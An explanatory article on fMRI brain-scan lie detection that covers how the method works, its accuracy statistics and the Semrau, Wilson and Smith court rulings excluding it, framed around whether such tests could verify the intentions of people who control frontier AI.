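# Why courts rejected brain-scan lie detection, and what that means for verifying the intentions of AI developers

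## What is a brain-scan lie test, and why consider one for AI developers?

A brain-scan lie test records people's brain activity while they answer questions, to try to tell whether they are lying. The best-known version uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Two American companies set out to sell such tests in 2006, and between 2010 and 2012 American courts refused to admit the results. Some writers have since proposed testing the honesty of the few people who control frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Outsiders cannot directly see what these people intend to do with the technology, and a spy among them, or someone planning to seize power, would deny it. *Transformative trustbuilding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that working lie detection could act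 as "an immune system for deceptively aligned humans", meaning people who only pretend to share the aims of those around them. Whether any test of the brain or body could verify an AI developer's intentions depends first on what such tests measure.

### How fMRI works

When someone performs a task, more blood flows to the parts of the brain involved. To researchers' surprise, these areas burn more glucose but no more oxygen, as Marcus Raichle, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis, explains in a chapter of *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009). The extra blood therefore brings in more oxygen than the tissue uses, and the scanner detects the surplus. It can do so because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in red blood cells, disturbs a magnetic field only after it has given up its oxygen. A busy area therefore returns a slightly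 stronger signal, which researchers call the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

Blood oxygen, the signal the scanner measures, begins to change one or two seconds after brain cells fire, according to Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*. The whole rise and fall takes about fifteen seconds, according to a patent application by Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania (Langleben (2005), *Functional brain imaging for detecting and assessing deception and concealed recognition*). A person can answer a yes-or-no question much faster than that, so the responses to successive answers overlap. Researchers vary the gaps between questions, repeat each type of question many times and use software to separate the responses.

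The BOLD signal also has no fixed zero. It shows only whether an area is more or less active than it was at another moment, so every fMRI experiment subtracts the images of one condition from those of another. To find the areas that respond to light, a researcher scans people in the light and in the dark, then subtracts the dark images from the light ones. For a lie test, the researcher subtracts the images of truthful answers from the images of lies. Langleben and Moriarty (2012) explain in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* that this method assumes the two conditions differ in only one respect. If the lies in an experiment also concern more memorable objects than the truths do, the difference image will reflect memory as well as lying, and a researcher can't tell from the image which is which.

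Researchers do the subtraction separately for each voxel, a cube of brain three or four millimetres across. With 30,000 voxels and the common statistical threshold of one false alarm in twenty, chance alone would produce about 1,500 "active" voxels, so careful researchers apply a much stricter threshold. A lie test has to give an answer about one person, and even with the stricter threshold, the difference image from one person is noisy. The clean pictures in newspapers and journals usually come from averaging a group, and Raichle warns that averaging removes whatever is peculiar to an individual.

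### Why a lie might show

The case for scanning liars rests on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so it does not require a "lying centre" in the brain. The truth comes to mind first, and a liar has to hold it back while producing something plausible instead. Langleben came to the subject through an interest in attention deficit disorder, a condition in which people often find it hard to hold back an impulse, according to Penn Current's *Truth and consequences* (2005). If lying takes this kind of control, areas towards the front of the brain that support control should be more active during lies than during truths. Many experiments have found roughly that pattern. They usually find no areas that are more active during truths than during lies, and Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen report that most neuroscientists take this as a sign that lying takes extra work.

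But the scan detects extra mental work, which people do for many reasons. The brain areas that do this work also support planning, attention and short-term memory, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. An honest witness who chooses his words carefully or suppresses his anger at an accusation is also holding something back. Simpson (2008), in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, raised this concern and found no data on how often it would make a truthful person look like a liar. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, trained a computer model to recognise lies from brain scans, but it identified selfish choices about as well in a game whose messages could be neither true nor false.

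The effort theory also implies that someone who sincerely believes a falsehood should pass, because they have no truth to hold back. Simpson recounts a lawsuit in which a patient accused her former psychotherapist of sexual abuse. Both took polygraph tests, and neither failed. The rest of the evidence suggested that the patient was deluded, and Simpson expected that a brain scan would have done no better.

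### The polygraph and EEG

The polygraph is the traditional lie detector. Its sensors record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), even practitioners do not claim that it measures deception directly. The examiner infers anxiety from a bodily reaction, then infers a lie from the anxiety. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who contributed to the volume by Bizzi and colleagues, points out that both inferences must be strong for the result to be strong evidence. The second is the obvious weak point, since an innocent person may be terrified that nobody will believe him.

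Much of the appeal of fMRI was that it seemed to detect lies without relying on anxiety. Langleben argued in his patent application that laboratory volunteers lie with the experimenter's permission, so they have little reason to feel guilty or afraid, and a method that detects their lies is probably detecting something other than fear. That seems right, but it also implies that a volunteer's lie is very different from a lie told when prison is at stake, and critics of the research have pressed that point ever since.

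Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, almost as it happens and without the delay of blood-flow measurements. Researchers who use it to study deception often look for a wave called the P300, which appears roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a person encounters something rare and meaningful. EEG equipment is far cheaper than an MRI scanner and much easier to move. But a scalp recording cannot establish for certain where in the brain a signal arose, while fMRI can place it to within about three millimetres. The P300 also shows at most that the person recognises something, not whether he will lie about it.

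### Two ways of asking the questions

No instrument is much use without planned questions, because the examiner always has to compare one reaction with another. Suppose someone has robbed a jewellery shop and the police have a suspect.

In a comparison question test, the examiner mixes direct questions about the crime ("Did you break into the jewellery shop on Thursday night?") with harmless questions ("Is today Tuesday?") and uncomfortable ones ("Have you ever stolen anything?"). Most people would like to answer no to the uncomfortable question, but few can do so honestly. In theory, an innocent suspect worries most about that question and a guilty suspect worries most about the one about the crime, so the examiner checks which of the two drew the larger reaction.

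The flaw is that an innocent suspect also knows which question could put him in prison. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, argues that both honest and dishonest suspects may react strongly to the accusing question, and adds that most researchers now think the format lacks a scientific foundation. American law enforcement agencies still prefer it. A brain scanner does not fix this flaw, because someone still has to choose comparison questions that affect an innocent person as much as the accusation does, and there is no objective way to match them.

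The concealed information test checks whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime, without accusing the suspect of it. The examiner asks whether the stolen item was a gold watch, then a diamond ring, a pearl necklace, a silver bracelet and an emerald brooch. The suspect answers no each time. If the thief took the watch, and only the thief and the police know it, then among suspects only the thief should react more strongly to the watch than to the other four items.

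This format is attractive because the examiner can calculate the risk of implicating an innocent person. With five equally plausible items, someone who knows nothing about the burglary has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the watch. If the examiner asks six such questions about different details, and a chance match on one doesn't affect the next, the chance that an innocent suspect reacts most strongly to the correct item every time is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. The examiner can also require fewer matches and calculate the risk for that threshold.

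The calculation no longer holds if the details have leaked, through a newspaper or through the police's own earlier questions. Even without a leak, the test detects knowledge rather than guilt, so a bystander who saw the watch being stolen would also react. Ben-Shakhar writes that only Japan uses the test routinely. Langleben and Moriarty write that American examiners complain it is often impractical to collect details that only the culprit knows. This problem is worse for questions about the future, because an examiner who wants to know what an AI developer is planning has no known details to put on the list, only guesses about the plan.

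### What an accuracy figure hides

To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. They have it in the laboratory because they usually tell the volunteers when to lie, but they seldom have it in a criminal case or a security interview.

When we know who actually lied, we can measure a test's sensitivity, which is the share of liars it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of truth-tellers it clears. The base rate is the share of liars among the people tested, so it describes the group, not the test. In an invented example, 100 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10 of them are lying.

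| | Test flags them | Test clears them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truth-tellers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The test is right about 89 of the 100 people, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 89% accurate. Yet 9 of the 17 people it flags told the truth. A test that cleared everyone would never catch a liar, but it would be right about 90 people and so more accurate by this measure.

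Published figures for the polygraph give a more realistic example of the same thing. Langleben and Moriarty cite an analysis for the US Department of Defense that put its sensitivity at 59% and its specificity at 92%. Simpson considered 75% and 65% the best estimate. In a group where half the people are liars, the two pairs of figures give similar overall accuracy, 75.5% and 70%, but very different errors. On the Defense Department's figures, the polygraph misses 41 of every 100 liars and wrongly flags 8 of every 100 truth-tellers. On Simpson's, it misses 25 and wrongly flags 35. A judge who fears convicting the innocent would much prefer a test with the first set of error rates, while someone trying to keep spies away from a frontier AI system might well choose one with the second.

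### The two companies

No Lie MRI, one of the two companies that marketed fMRI lie tests, advertised an accuracy of "over 90%" on its website and estimated that the finished product would reach 99%. The other, Cephos Corporation, promised "a high degree of accuracy". Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, quoted both claims in her chapter in the volume by Bizzi and colleagues and argued that the research behind them did not show that the method would work on real lies.

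Both companies started in 2006 and drew on university research. Cephos licensed a method from the psychiatrist Andrew Kozel, whose volunteers took a ring or a watch from a drawer and then denied it in the scanner. For real cases, Kozel's group suggested that the examiner first put the client through the mock theft, and scan again with questions about the case only if the first scans could separate that person's lies from truth. The patent, Kozel (2011), *Systems and methods for detecting deception by measuring brain activity*, belongs to the research foundation of the Medical University of South Carolina in Charleston. (Langleben and Moriarty name the University of South Carolina, a separate institution.) Kozel applied for the patent in June 2005 and received it in March 2011.

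No Lie MRI used a method from the University of Pennsylvania, where volunteers lied about which playing card they held and a machine-learning program sorted the scans. Langleben first filed for a patent in June 2001, the year the first fMRI study of lying appeared. His application also covered a way to measure how films and advertisements affect an audience.

Cephos and No Lie MRI hoped to find customers in hiring, national security and the law, and neither had to prove to a regulator that its test worked. Greely found in 2009 that American law left lie detection almost unregulated outside employment, and he wanted the government to require proof that a test worked before it could be sold, as it does for new drugs. In 2010 litigants in New York and Tennessee offered testimony from Cephos's chief executive, Steven Laken, and both judges refused to admit it.

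## Why did courts keep fMRI lie tests out?

Both judges who ruled on Laken's testimony in 2010 doubted that fMRI could reliably detect lies, and both objected to an expert telling a jury whom to believe. Better research could resolve the doubt about reliability, but the second objection would apply even to a perfect lie detector. American courts had raised both objections to older lie tests long before anyone used fMRI to test a suspect.

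### The rules on scientific evidence

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted a scientist to tell the jury about a "deception test" based on his blood pressure. The theory, much like the one behind fMRI lie tests, was that lying takes effort, but here the effort was supposed to show in blood pressure. The trial judge refused to hear the scientist and also turned down an offer to run the test in front of the jury. The Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld the conviction. It held that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can rely on it in court, and that the blood pressure test had not. New York and Maryland still used this *Frye* standard when fMRI tests reached their courts.

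In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye standard, under which general acceptance among scientists in the field was the only test. Under the Daubert standard, a federal trial judge has to decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and whether it fits the question in the case. The judge considers whether researchers can test the method and have done so, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether there are standards for carrying it out, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

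Rule 702, the federal rule that Daubert interpreted, lets a qualified expert testify if the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts, and uses reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Separately, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence when the risk that it will mislead, confuse or unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

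Rule 702 has become stricter since the fMRI cases, at least on paper. Since 1 December 2023, it has required the side offering an expert to show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* describes this as a correction, because many courts had been misapplying the rule. Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* explains that the amendment also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. In a note accompanying the amendment, the rule-makers tell forensic experts not to claim 100% certainty if their method is subjective, according to JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*. The amendment would probably not have changed the result in the federal fMRI case,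 because the judge already applied the more-likely-than-not test. But it should discourage a future judge from admitting a doubtful brain scan and leaving the jury to decide whether it is reliable.

The Supreme Court came closest to the subject in *U.S. v. Scheffer* (1998). An Air Force examiner gave an airman a polygraph test and found "no deception" when he denied using drugs since enlisting, but a urine test found methamphetamine. The airman wanted to use the polygraph result at his court-martial, but a military rule banned all such evidence. The justices upheld the ban 8–1 because there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable", as CBS News reported in *Justices Uphold Lie-Detector Ban*. Justice Clarence Thomas (1998), in *United States v. Scheffer*, also argued that lie tests diminish the jury's role in judging credibility, but only three other justices joined that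 part of his opinion. The ruling allowed courts to exclude polygraph evidence but did not require them to. Most exclude it unless both sides have agreed to use it, according to Langleben and Moriarty.

### The charges against Lorne Semrau

The fullest test of fMRI evidence came in the prosecution of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee. His two companies arranged for psychiatrists to see patients in nursing homes and billed Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programmes, using a numerical code for each type of service. In July 2003 Medicare cut its payment in Mississippi from $37 to $23 for the code the psychiatrists usually circled. Twenty days later one of the companies began billing there under a code that paid $45, and in August Semrau told his staff to use the better-paid code for every visit that a psychiatrist had marked with the old one.

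Prosecutors accused Semrau of causing about $3 million in fraudulent bills. Some of the charges concerned the AIMS test, a test for involuntary movements, which he had billed separately although it was supposed to be part of a routine visit. Semrau said that the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from the insurance company that handled the claims. To convict him of fraud, the government had to prove that he intended to defraud. His intent was therefore central to the case, and in late 2009 his lawyer asked Cephos for a brain scan.

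Magistrate Judge Tu Pham of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee described the testing in his *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010). Laken agreed to do the work and testify for free, and acknowledged that his company stood to gain if courts accepted such evidence. He and the defence lawyer wrote the questions about the charges together. The prosecutors didn't know the test was taking place, so they couldn't suggest questions or watch.

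During each scan, a screen showed Semrau questions such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?", each with an instruction to lie or tell the truth. Laken used harmless questions, such as whether Semrau liked to swim, as a baseline. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* explains that Cephos then compared activity in three brain regions during his supposed lies and his supposed truths. If the regions were more active while he denied the fraud, Cephos concluded that the denials were lies, and if they were less active, that the denials were honest.

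Cephos planned two scans, one for each group of charges, and ended up doing three.

| Scan | Subject | Cephos's result | Jury's later verdict on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009, from about 6 a.m. | Billing visits under the better-paid code | Not deceptive | Guilty on three counts, acquitted on others |
| 30 December 2009, after a short break | Billing for AIMS tests | Deceptive | Not guilty |
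| 12 January 2010, about 7 p.m. | AIMS tests again, with shorter questions | Not deceptive | Not guilty |

The jury, which heard none of this, convicted Semrau on a subject where he had passed and acquitted him on the one where he had failed. The verdicts do not prove the scans wrong, since jurors also acquit people who are probably guilty. Semrau may also have been honest about most of the bills and dishonest about a few. In the appeal ruling, *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), Judge Jane Stranch observed that a finding of "not deceptive" about the whole alleged scheme was fully consistent with guilt on a small part of it.

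### How Cephos explained the failed scan

Laken thought fatigue might have affected the failed scan. Semrau had complained that he was very tired and had trouble reading the long questions, and one study had suggested that accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points as people tired. But Semrau had also mentioned fatigue after the scan he passed, and Laken conceded that the first result might be inaccurate too.

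He also wrote in his report that when someone claims to be telling the truth, a "deceptive" result is accurate only 6% of the time. By that figure, a person who failed the test was very likely telling the truth. Peter Imrey, a biostatistician at the Cleveland Clinic who testified for the government, called the claim "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect".

Imrey was right. The 6% was the method's specificity in one 2009 study, meaning that it cleared only 6% of the people who were telling the truth. The chance that someone who fails is lying also depends on what share of liars the test catches and what share of the people tested are lying. Suppose 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers take a test that catches every liar and clears 6% of the truth-tellers. It flags all 100 liars and 94 of the truth-tellers, so about 52% of the people it flags are lying. A failed test with that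 specificity gives almost no information about whether the person lied, and it doesn't show that he told the truth.

Laken told the court that the method had "a huge false positive problem" and misclassified truth-tellers as liars around 60% to 70% of the time. But his report described a finding like the one from the third scan as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person".

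The retest troubled both courts. None of the studies Laken cited had rescanned people who failed, and Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again. Stranch pointed out that a test with so many false alarms could give an examiner a reason to keep scanning anyone until he passed. Retesting also helps liars. If a test misses one liar in ten, and its errors are independent from one scan to the next, a liar who takes it five times has a 41% chance of passing at least once.

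### What a pass would have shown

Even if the scan had worked perfectly, the jury wouldn't have learned which of Semrau's answers were true. A prosecutor read out questions from the first scan and asked Laken whether Semrau had answered each one truthfully. Laken said he didn't know. He could say only that Semrau was truthful "overall", and he agreed that Semrau might have lied on some. On appeal, Stranch noted that Laken couldn't say what share of the answers could be lies without changing the result.

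Laken tried to show that even one lie might be enough to make someone fail the test. He told the court about a couple who came to him for a test. The woman wrote about 20 questions, and the man failed. When she confronted him, he admitted to lying on one question, but Laken acknowledged that nobody knew whether the man had lied on others. The story can't be used to estimate how often a person could tell one important lie among many truths and pass.

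Laken also accepted that the scan could show only whether Semrau believed his answers on the day of the test. It couldn't show what he had intended when he sent the bills six to eight years earlier, and he might since have persuaded himself that the billing was proper. Laken knew of no research on the effect of a "long-term lie".

### How the method fared under Daubert

Pham accepted that Laken was qualified to testify about fMRI lie detection, and the government didn't dispute it. He also found in Semrau's favour on testing and peer review, because researchers had tested the theory in the laboratory and journals had published their work. In a footnote, though, he noted that the thirteen studies from 2001 to 2008 had only 5 to 31 participants each, and that only three of them tried to tell lies from truth in an individual rather than in a group average.

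The evidence scholar David Kaye, in the blog post *More on Semrau* (2012), thought the courts gave the method too much credit for being testable. He pointed out that one can also test the theory that the moon will turn to green cheese in 2075. The important question is whether the published tests support the method, and a judge has to read them to answer it.

The method failed on its error rate. According to Pham, Laken's group had published accuracy figures of 86% to 93%. According to Stranch, Laken gave a range of 86% to 97% at the hearing. Under cross-examination, Laken conceded that accuracy had dropped to 71% in a 2009 study of a staged act of sabotage. Imrey objected that all these figures came from very few people. Pham didn't settle what the laboratory error rate was, because he found "no known error rates for fMRI-based lie detection outside the laboratory setting". He relied partly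 on *United States v. Cordoba*, a 1999 polygraph case in which a federal appeals court accepted that laboratory error rates of 5% to 10% did not carry over to real examinations.

Some of the strongest evidence against Laken came from articles by his colleagues and from the sabotage paper, which he had co-written. That paper warned that the experiment did not match the jeopardy of real testing. Semrau was 63, and the paper also said that nobody knew whether the method worked on people outside the ages of 18 to 50. In 2008 three researchers who worked closely with Laken, two of them scientific advisers to Cephos, had written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". All three submitted affidavits supporting Semrau's side, but none claimed that fMRI had since become ready.

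Pham also found that real-world tests had no established standards. Cephos had a protocol, but Laken appeared to have broken it by scanning Semrau again. Scientists in the field also did not generally accept the method for use outside the laboratory, and Pham quoted several who had said so in print, including Kanwisher and Simpson.

Kaye complained that the appeal court, which adopted most of this reasoning, treated separate questions as one. A laboratory can have strict standards for giving a test even if the test doesn't work on real criminals, and scientists don't always need field trials before they accept a method. Fingerprint examiners can show in a laboratory that they can match prints, because a print is the same whether or not it was left at a crime. But brain activity might well change when the person lying is afraid of prison. For that reason, Kaye found the court's conclusion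 "difficult to dispute", although he criticized its reasoning.

### The separate grounds under Rule 403

Pham also recommended excluding the testimony under Rule 403, for reasons that would have been enough without the scientific ones. Semrau had arranged the test without telling the government. He risked nothing by taking it because, as Laken testified, nobody would have released an unfavourable result. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, had already rejected secret polygraph tests for this reason in an arson case and a marijuana case. The same problem applies to any test that a person can take privately before deciding whether to publish the result, including one volunteered by an AI company.

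The same court had also held that using a lie test solely to support a witness's credibility is highly prejudicial when the verdict depends on whether jurors believe him. Pham added that an opinion about Semrau's truthfulness "overall" would not help jurors decide whether to believe any particular thing he said.

The trial judge adopted Pham's report in full. In June 2010 the jury convicted Semrau on three counts of health care fraud, and he received an eighteen-month prison sentence. On appeal, his lawyers relied on a 1993 decision in which the Sixth Circuit admitted DNA evidence, then still new, and said that "Every useful new development must have its first day in court." Stranch answered that DNA experts tell jurors something they could not otherwise know, while a lie-detection expert gives them one more opinion about whether to believe a witness.

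She and her two colleagues upheld the exclusion unanimously in September 2012, under both rules. Greely, in *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau*, called it the right decision on what was then known. (He was not a neutral observer, since he and colleagues at his Stanford centre had given information to the prosecutor before the 2010 hearing.)

The appeals court's decision has limited reach. On expert testimony, an appeals court decides only whether the trial court abused its discretion, and it can't consider research published after the trial court ruled. Other federal circuits don't have to follow the decision. Both opinions left room for a better test. Stranch called the prospect of admitting fMRI evidence "undoubtedly intriguing and, perhaps, a little scary". Pham wrote that courts might one day admit it even without a measured real-world error rate, if the research, the standards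 and scientific acceptance all improved.

### Wilson and Smith

The New York ruling came on 14 May 2010, the second day of the Semrau hearing. Cynette Wilson was suing Corestaff, a temporary employment agency that she said had punished her for reporting an offensive photograph faxed to her workstation. Her case depended heavily on Ronald Armstrong, the only witness who would say that a Corestaff employee had told him not to give her more work because of her complaint. She wanted Laken to testify that Armstrong was "to a very high probability" telling the truth.

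In *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P.* (2010), Judge Robert Miller excluded the fMRI lie test without holding a hearing on the science. New York courts allow expert testimony only on matters beyond an ordinary juror's understanding, and he held that jurors can decide for themselves whether a witness is believable. In his view, that was enough to exclude the test. He quoted a warning from a 1959 New York decision that jurors who heard expert testimony on credibility would have to decide which expert to believe before deciding whether to believe the witness. He added that even a "cursory review" of the literature showed that scientists did not accept fMRI lie detection as reliable. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

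Gary Smith, on trial for murder in Maryland, offered a favourable report from No Lie MRI. Judge Eric Johnson gave the science much more attention than Miller had, holding three days of hearings before the trial. In August 2012 he excluded the report under the Frye standard because the method "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community", according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. He said of the experts who appeared before him, "These are brilliant people, and they don't agree." Smith did not raise the scan in his later appeal.

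### What judges have heard since 2012

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the official handbook for federal judges, covers brain-scan lie tests in its *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (National Academies, 2025). The guide reports that no court is known to have admitted fMRI lie-detection evidence, and it identifies no reported attempts to introduce it after 2012. Laken testified that he had presented such evidence once in South Carolina, after a conviction, but it is unclear what the court did with it, and nobody seems to have challenged it. Cephos stopped selling the scans some time after 2012.

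The handbook leaves the question open for judges. It sets out weaknesses in the research, including that no independent group had replicated any team's findings and that volunteers who lie on instruction are unlike defendants, but it warns that the science could well return to court. It also points out that people can still use lie tests elsewhere when courts exclude them at trial. Police use the polygraph in investigations, and a defence lawyer can show a prosecutor a favourable result in the hope of getting charges dropped.

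Langleben and Moriarty identified other ways brain scans could be admitted in court. In death penalty cases, defendants have a constitutional right to present evidence that might persuade a jury to spare them, and judges often apply looser standards to it. In 2009, an Illinois court allowed an expert to discuss a murderer's fMRI scans as evidence of psychopathy, but did not let the jury see the images. Courts might one day accept a similar argument for admitting a scan offered as evidence that a defendant's remorse is sincere.

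### Doubts about the science and doubts about juries

The three rulings mixed reasons that better research could remove with reasons that it could not.

| Reason | Case | Would a more accurate test remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No known error rate for real lies | Semrau | Yes, if someone could measure the rate |
| No established standards for testing | Semrau | Yes, once the field agreed on some |
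| No general acceptance among scientists | Semrau, Wilson, Smith | Probably, over time |
| Result covers the answers only as a whole | Semrau | Yes, if it could judge single answers |
| Other side had no part in the test | Semrau | No, but both sides could agree to the test beforehand |
| Jurors should decide whom to believe | Wilson, and partly Semrau | No |

The last reason has less legal authority than its place in these opinions suggests. Stranch quoted Scheffer on the "aura of infallibility" that might lead jurors to stop judging credibility for themselves, but only four justices joined that part of the Scheffer opinion. Courts also make exceptions, often letting psychologists explain why people make false confessions or why eyewitnesses misidentify suspects. This testimony helps jurors judge a witness without telling them whether he is honest.

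This objection would not apply to a government or company board that wanted to test AI developers, because it would have no jury to protect. The scientific objections would still apply in full, and so would the objection to a test that only one side controls.

### Are courts asking too much?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer objected in 2010 that courts hold this evidence to a higher standard than ordinary testimony. A witness can testify without a known error rate, and the jurors who judge his honesty from his voice and manner don't have one either. Langleben and Moriarty cite Schauer on the unreliability of jurors' credibility judgments, along with research that found people only modestly better than chance at spotting a lie face to face. A scan that was right three times in four would then be an improvement, even if no scientist considered it well established. Laken made the same comparison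 more bluntly: "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day."

The argument is most persuasive when a criminal defendant offers the scan. He needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, and fairly weak evidence can sometimes do that.

Langleben and Moriarty add that courts routinely admit handwriting and tool-mark comparisons, which have less experimental support than fMRI. An expert could give the jury a probability instead of declaring a witness truthful, and studies suggest that jurors can use the probabilities in DNA evidence reasonably well. The fear that brain images will dazzle jurors also looks weaker than it once did. A large 2011 study of mock juries found that the images did not affect their decisions, although a neurological explanation of the defendant's state of mind swayed jurors more than a psychological one. Richard Easton, in *Overcoming objections to the admissibility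 of lie-detection evidence*, would admit lie tests as long as lawyers could cross-examine the experts robustly. The Semrau hearing gives his view some support, because cross-examination exposed many of the test's worst weaknesses.

Stranch doubted that jurors could weigh those weaknesses. Most have no advanced scientific training, and she thought an expert dispute over whether laboratory findings applied to Semrau would confuse them more than it helped them. A lawyer can also question a witness about each thing he said, and the witness can't withdraw an answer that goes badly. Semrau's privately arranged scans lacked both safeguards, because Laken couldn't vouch for any individual answer and the defence could have kept all three scans secret.

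The more serious problem with Schauer's comparison is that no one has measured how accurate the scans are on real defendants. A scan beats a juror's intuition only if it stays reasonably accurate when a frightened defendant lies about something he did years ago, and the published rates come from volunteers in experiments. An expert therefore can't honestly tell jurors how likely the scan is to be right. If its true accuracy were close to chance, jurors would hear a confident-sounding opinion that was no better than a guess.

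The weakness of handwriting analysis is not a good reason to admit another unproven method either. Langleben and Moriarty cite a 2009 National Research Council report that linked unproven forensic science to wrongful convictions, and they warn that a technique is hard to remove once courts admit it. Although Langleben had helped invent fMRI lie detection, he and Moriarty agreed with Pham that its real-life error rate was unknown. They wanted publicly funded clinical trials at several centres to measure it.

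## How well do the scans tell lies from truth in the laboratory?

In the mock-theft experiments behind Cephos's fMRI lie test, published accuracy rates ranged from 71% to 90%, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. Those rates don't measure how well the test can tell whether a person has lied at all, because every volunteer lied and the researchers only had to work out which answers were the lies. When Kozel's group tried to tell liars from honest volunteers, their method flagged most of the honest ones as liars.

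### From group averages to individuals

The earliest fMRI studies of lying averaged brain activity across a group of people, so they couldn't show whether any one person was lying. In 2002 Langleben's team had volunteers deny holding one playing card and admit to holding another, then looked for areas that were more active on average during the lies. Other researchers ran similar experiments. *Playing Devil's advocate*, a critical review by the psychiatrist Sean Spence, counted 16 published studies, most of which had found more activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when people lied.

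A real difference between averages can still be useless for judging one person. Men are taller than women on average, but you can't reliably tell a stranger's sex from height alone. Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, accepted that the scans' practical value would depend on how well they classified single answers from single people. In another playing-card experiment, their statistical model classified 78% of the answers correctly. Christos Davatzikos and colleagues then applied a machine-learning program to scans of 22 people from the same experiment and reached 88% accuracy on people whose scans had not been used to train it.

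Both results could have another explanation. Volunteers pressed the button for telling the truth much less often than the button for lying, so the software may have learned to recognise an unusual finger movement.

*Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiment in which volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and then denied taking either, so they were lying about only one of the objects. The researchers judged the scan as a whole instead of each answer. They subtracted the images for neutral questions from the images for the ring questions, did the same for the watch questions, and counted the active voxels in three areas towards the front of the brain. They took the object with the higher count to be the stolen one.

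Researchers built the method on scans of 30 people, and it picked the right object for 93% of them. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the three brain areas to fit those same people. On 31 new volunteers, the method was right 28 times, or 90%.

Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009), in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception*, repeated the experiment in Dallas with a different scanner. They promised each volunteer an extra $50 if Kozel couldn't tell when the volunteer was lying, and eventually paid everyone. The method was right for 25 of 29 people, or 86%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 96%. Laken analysed the scans without knowing who had taken what, and he and Kozel reached the same answer for every volunteer, so wishful interpretation is unlikely to explain the result.

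These are respectable results, but a coin toss would have picked the right object half the time. And if a volunteer had taken neither the ring nor the watch, the software would still have picked the object with the higher count. So none of these accuracy rates can show how often an honest person would fail.

### The mock sabotage study

Kozel's group finally included honest people in the sabotage experiment that Laken had to defend in court. They scanned 57 people, who all denied a staged act of sabotage that only some of them had carried out. Afterwards the participants did the ring-and-watch test, to check whether the method worked on each of them. It picked the right object for only 71% of them. The main results come from the roughly 25 people who passed this check.

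The scan flagged every saboteur (100% sensitivity) but cleared only 33% of the people who had done nothing (33% specificity). At those rates, a group of 100 saboteurs and 100 innocent people would produce 167 flags, 100 correct and 67 wrong. A flagged person in that group would have a 60% chance of being guilty, compared with 50% before the test.

Kozel and colleagues offered several reasons for the drop to 71% on the ring-and-watch test. To save time, they had left out one category of question, which made the comparison less precise. The volunteers did this test last and may have been tired, and nobody had offered them money to fool the researchers. The sabotage questions had been cut down in the same way, which may have hurt that result too. But imprecision alone should produce missed lies as well as false alarms, and all the errors on the sabotage test were false alarms. A likelier explanation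 is that questions about sabotage raised brain activity in innocent people as well, which is the old flaw of the comparison question test.

Lawyers and judges in the Semrau case quoted several figures from this one experiment. *More on Semrau* criticizes the appeals court for not making clear which error rate applied to what.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 71% accuracy | Picking which object a person took, when everyone had taken one |
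| 100% sensitivity | Saboteurs flagged |
| 33% specificity | Innocent people cleared, as published |
| 60% to 70% false alarms | Laken's description of how often truth-tellers fail |
| 6% of truth-tellers cleared | Laken's other description, under cross-examination |

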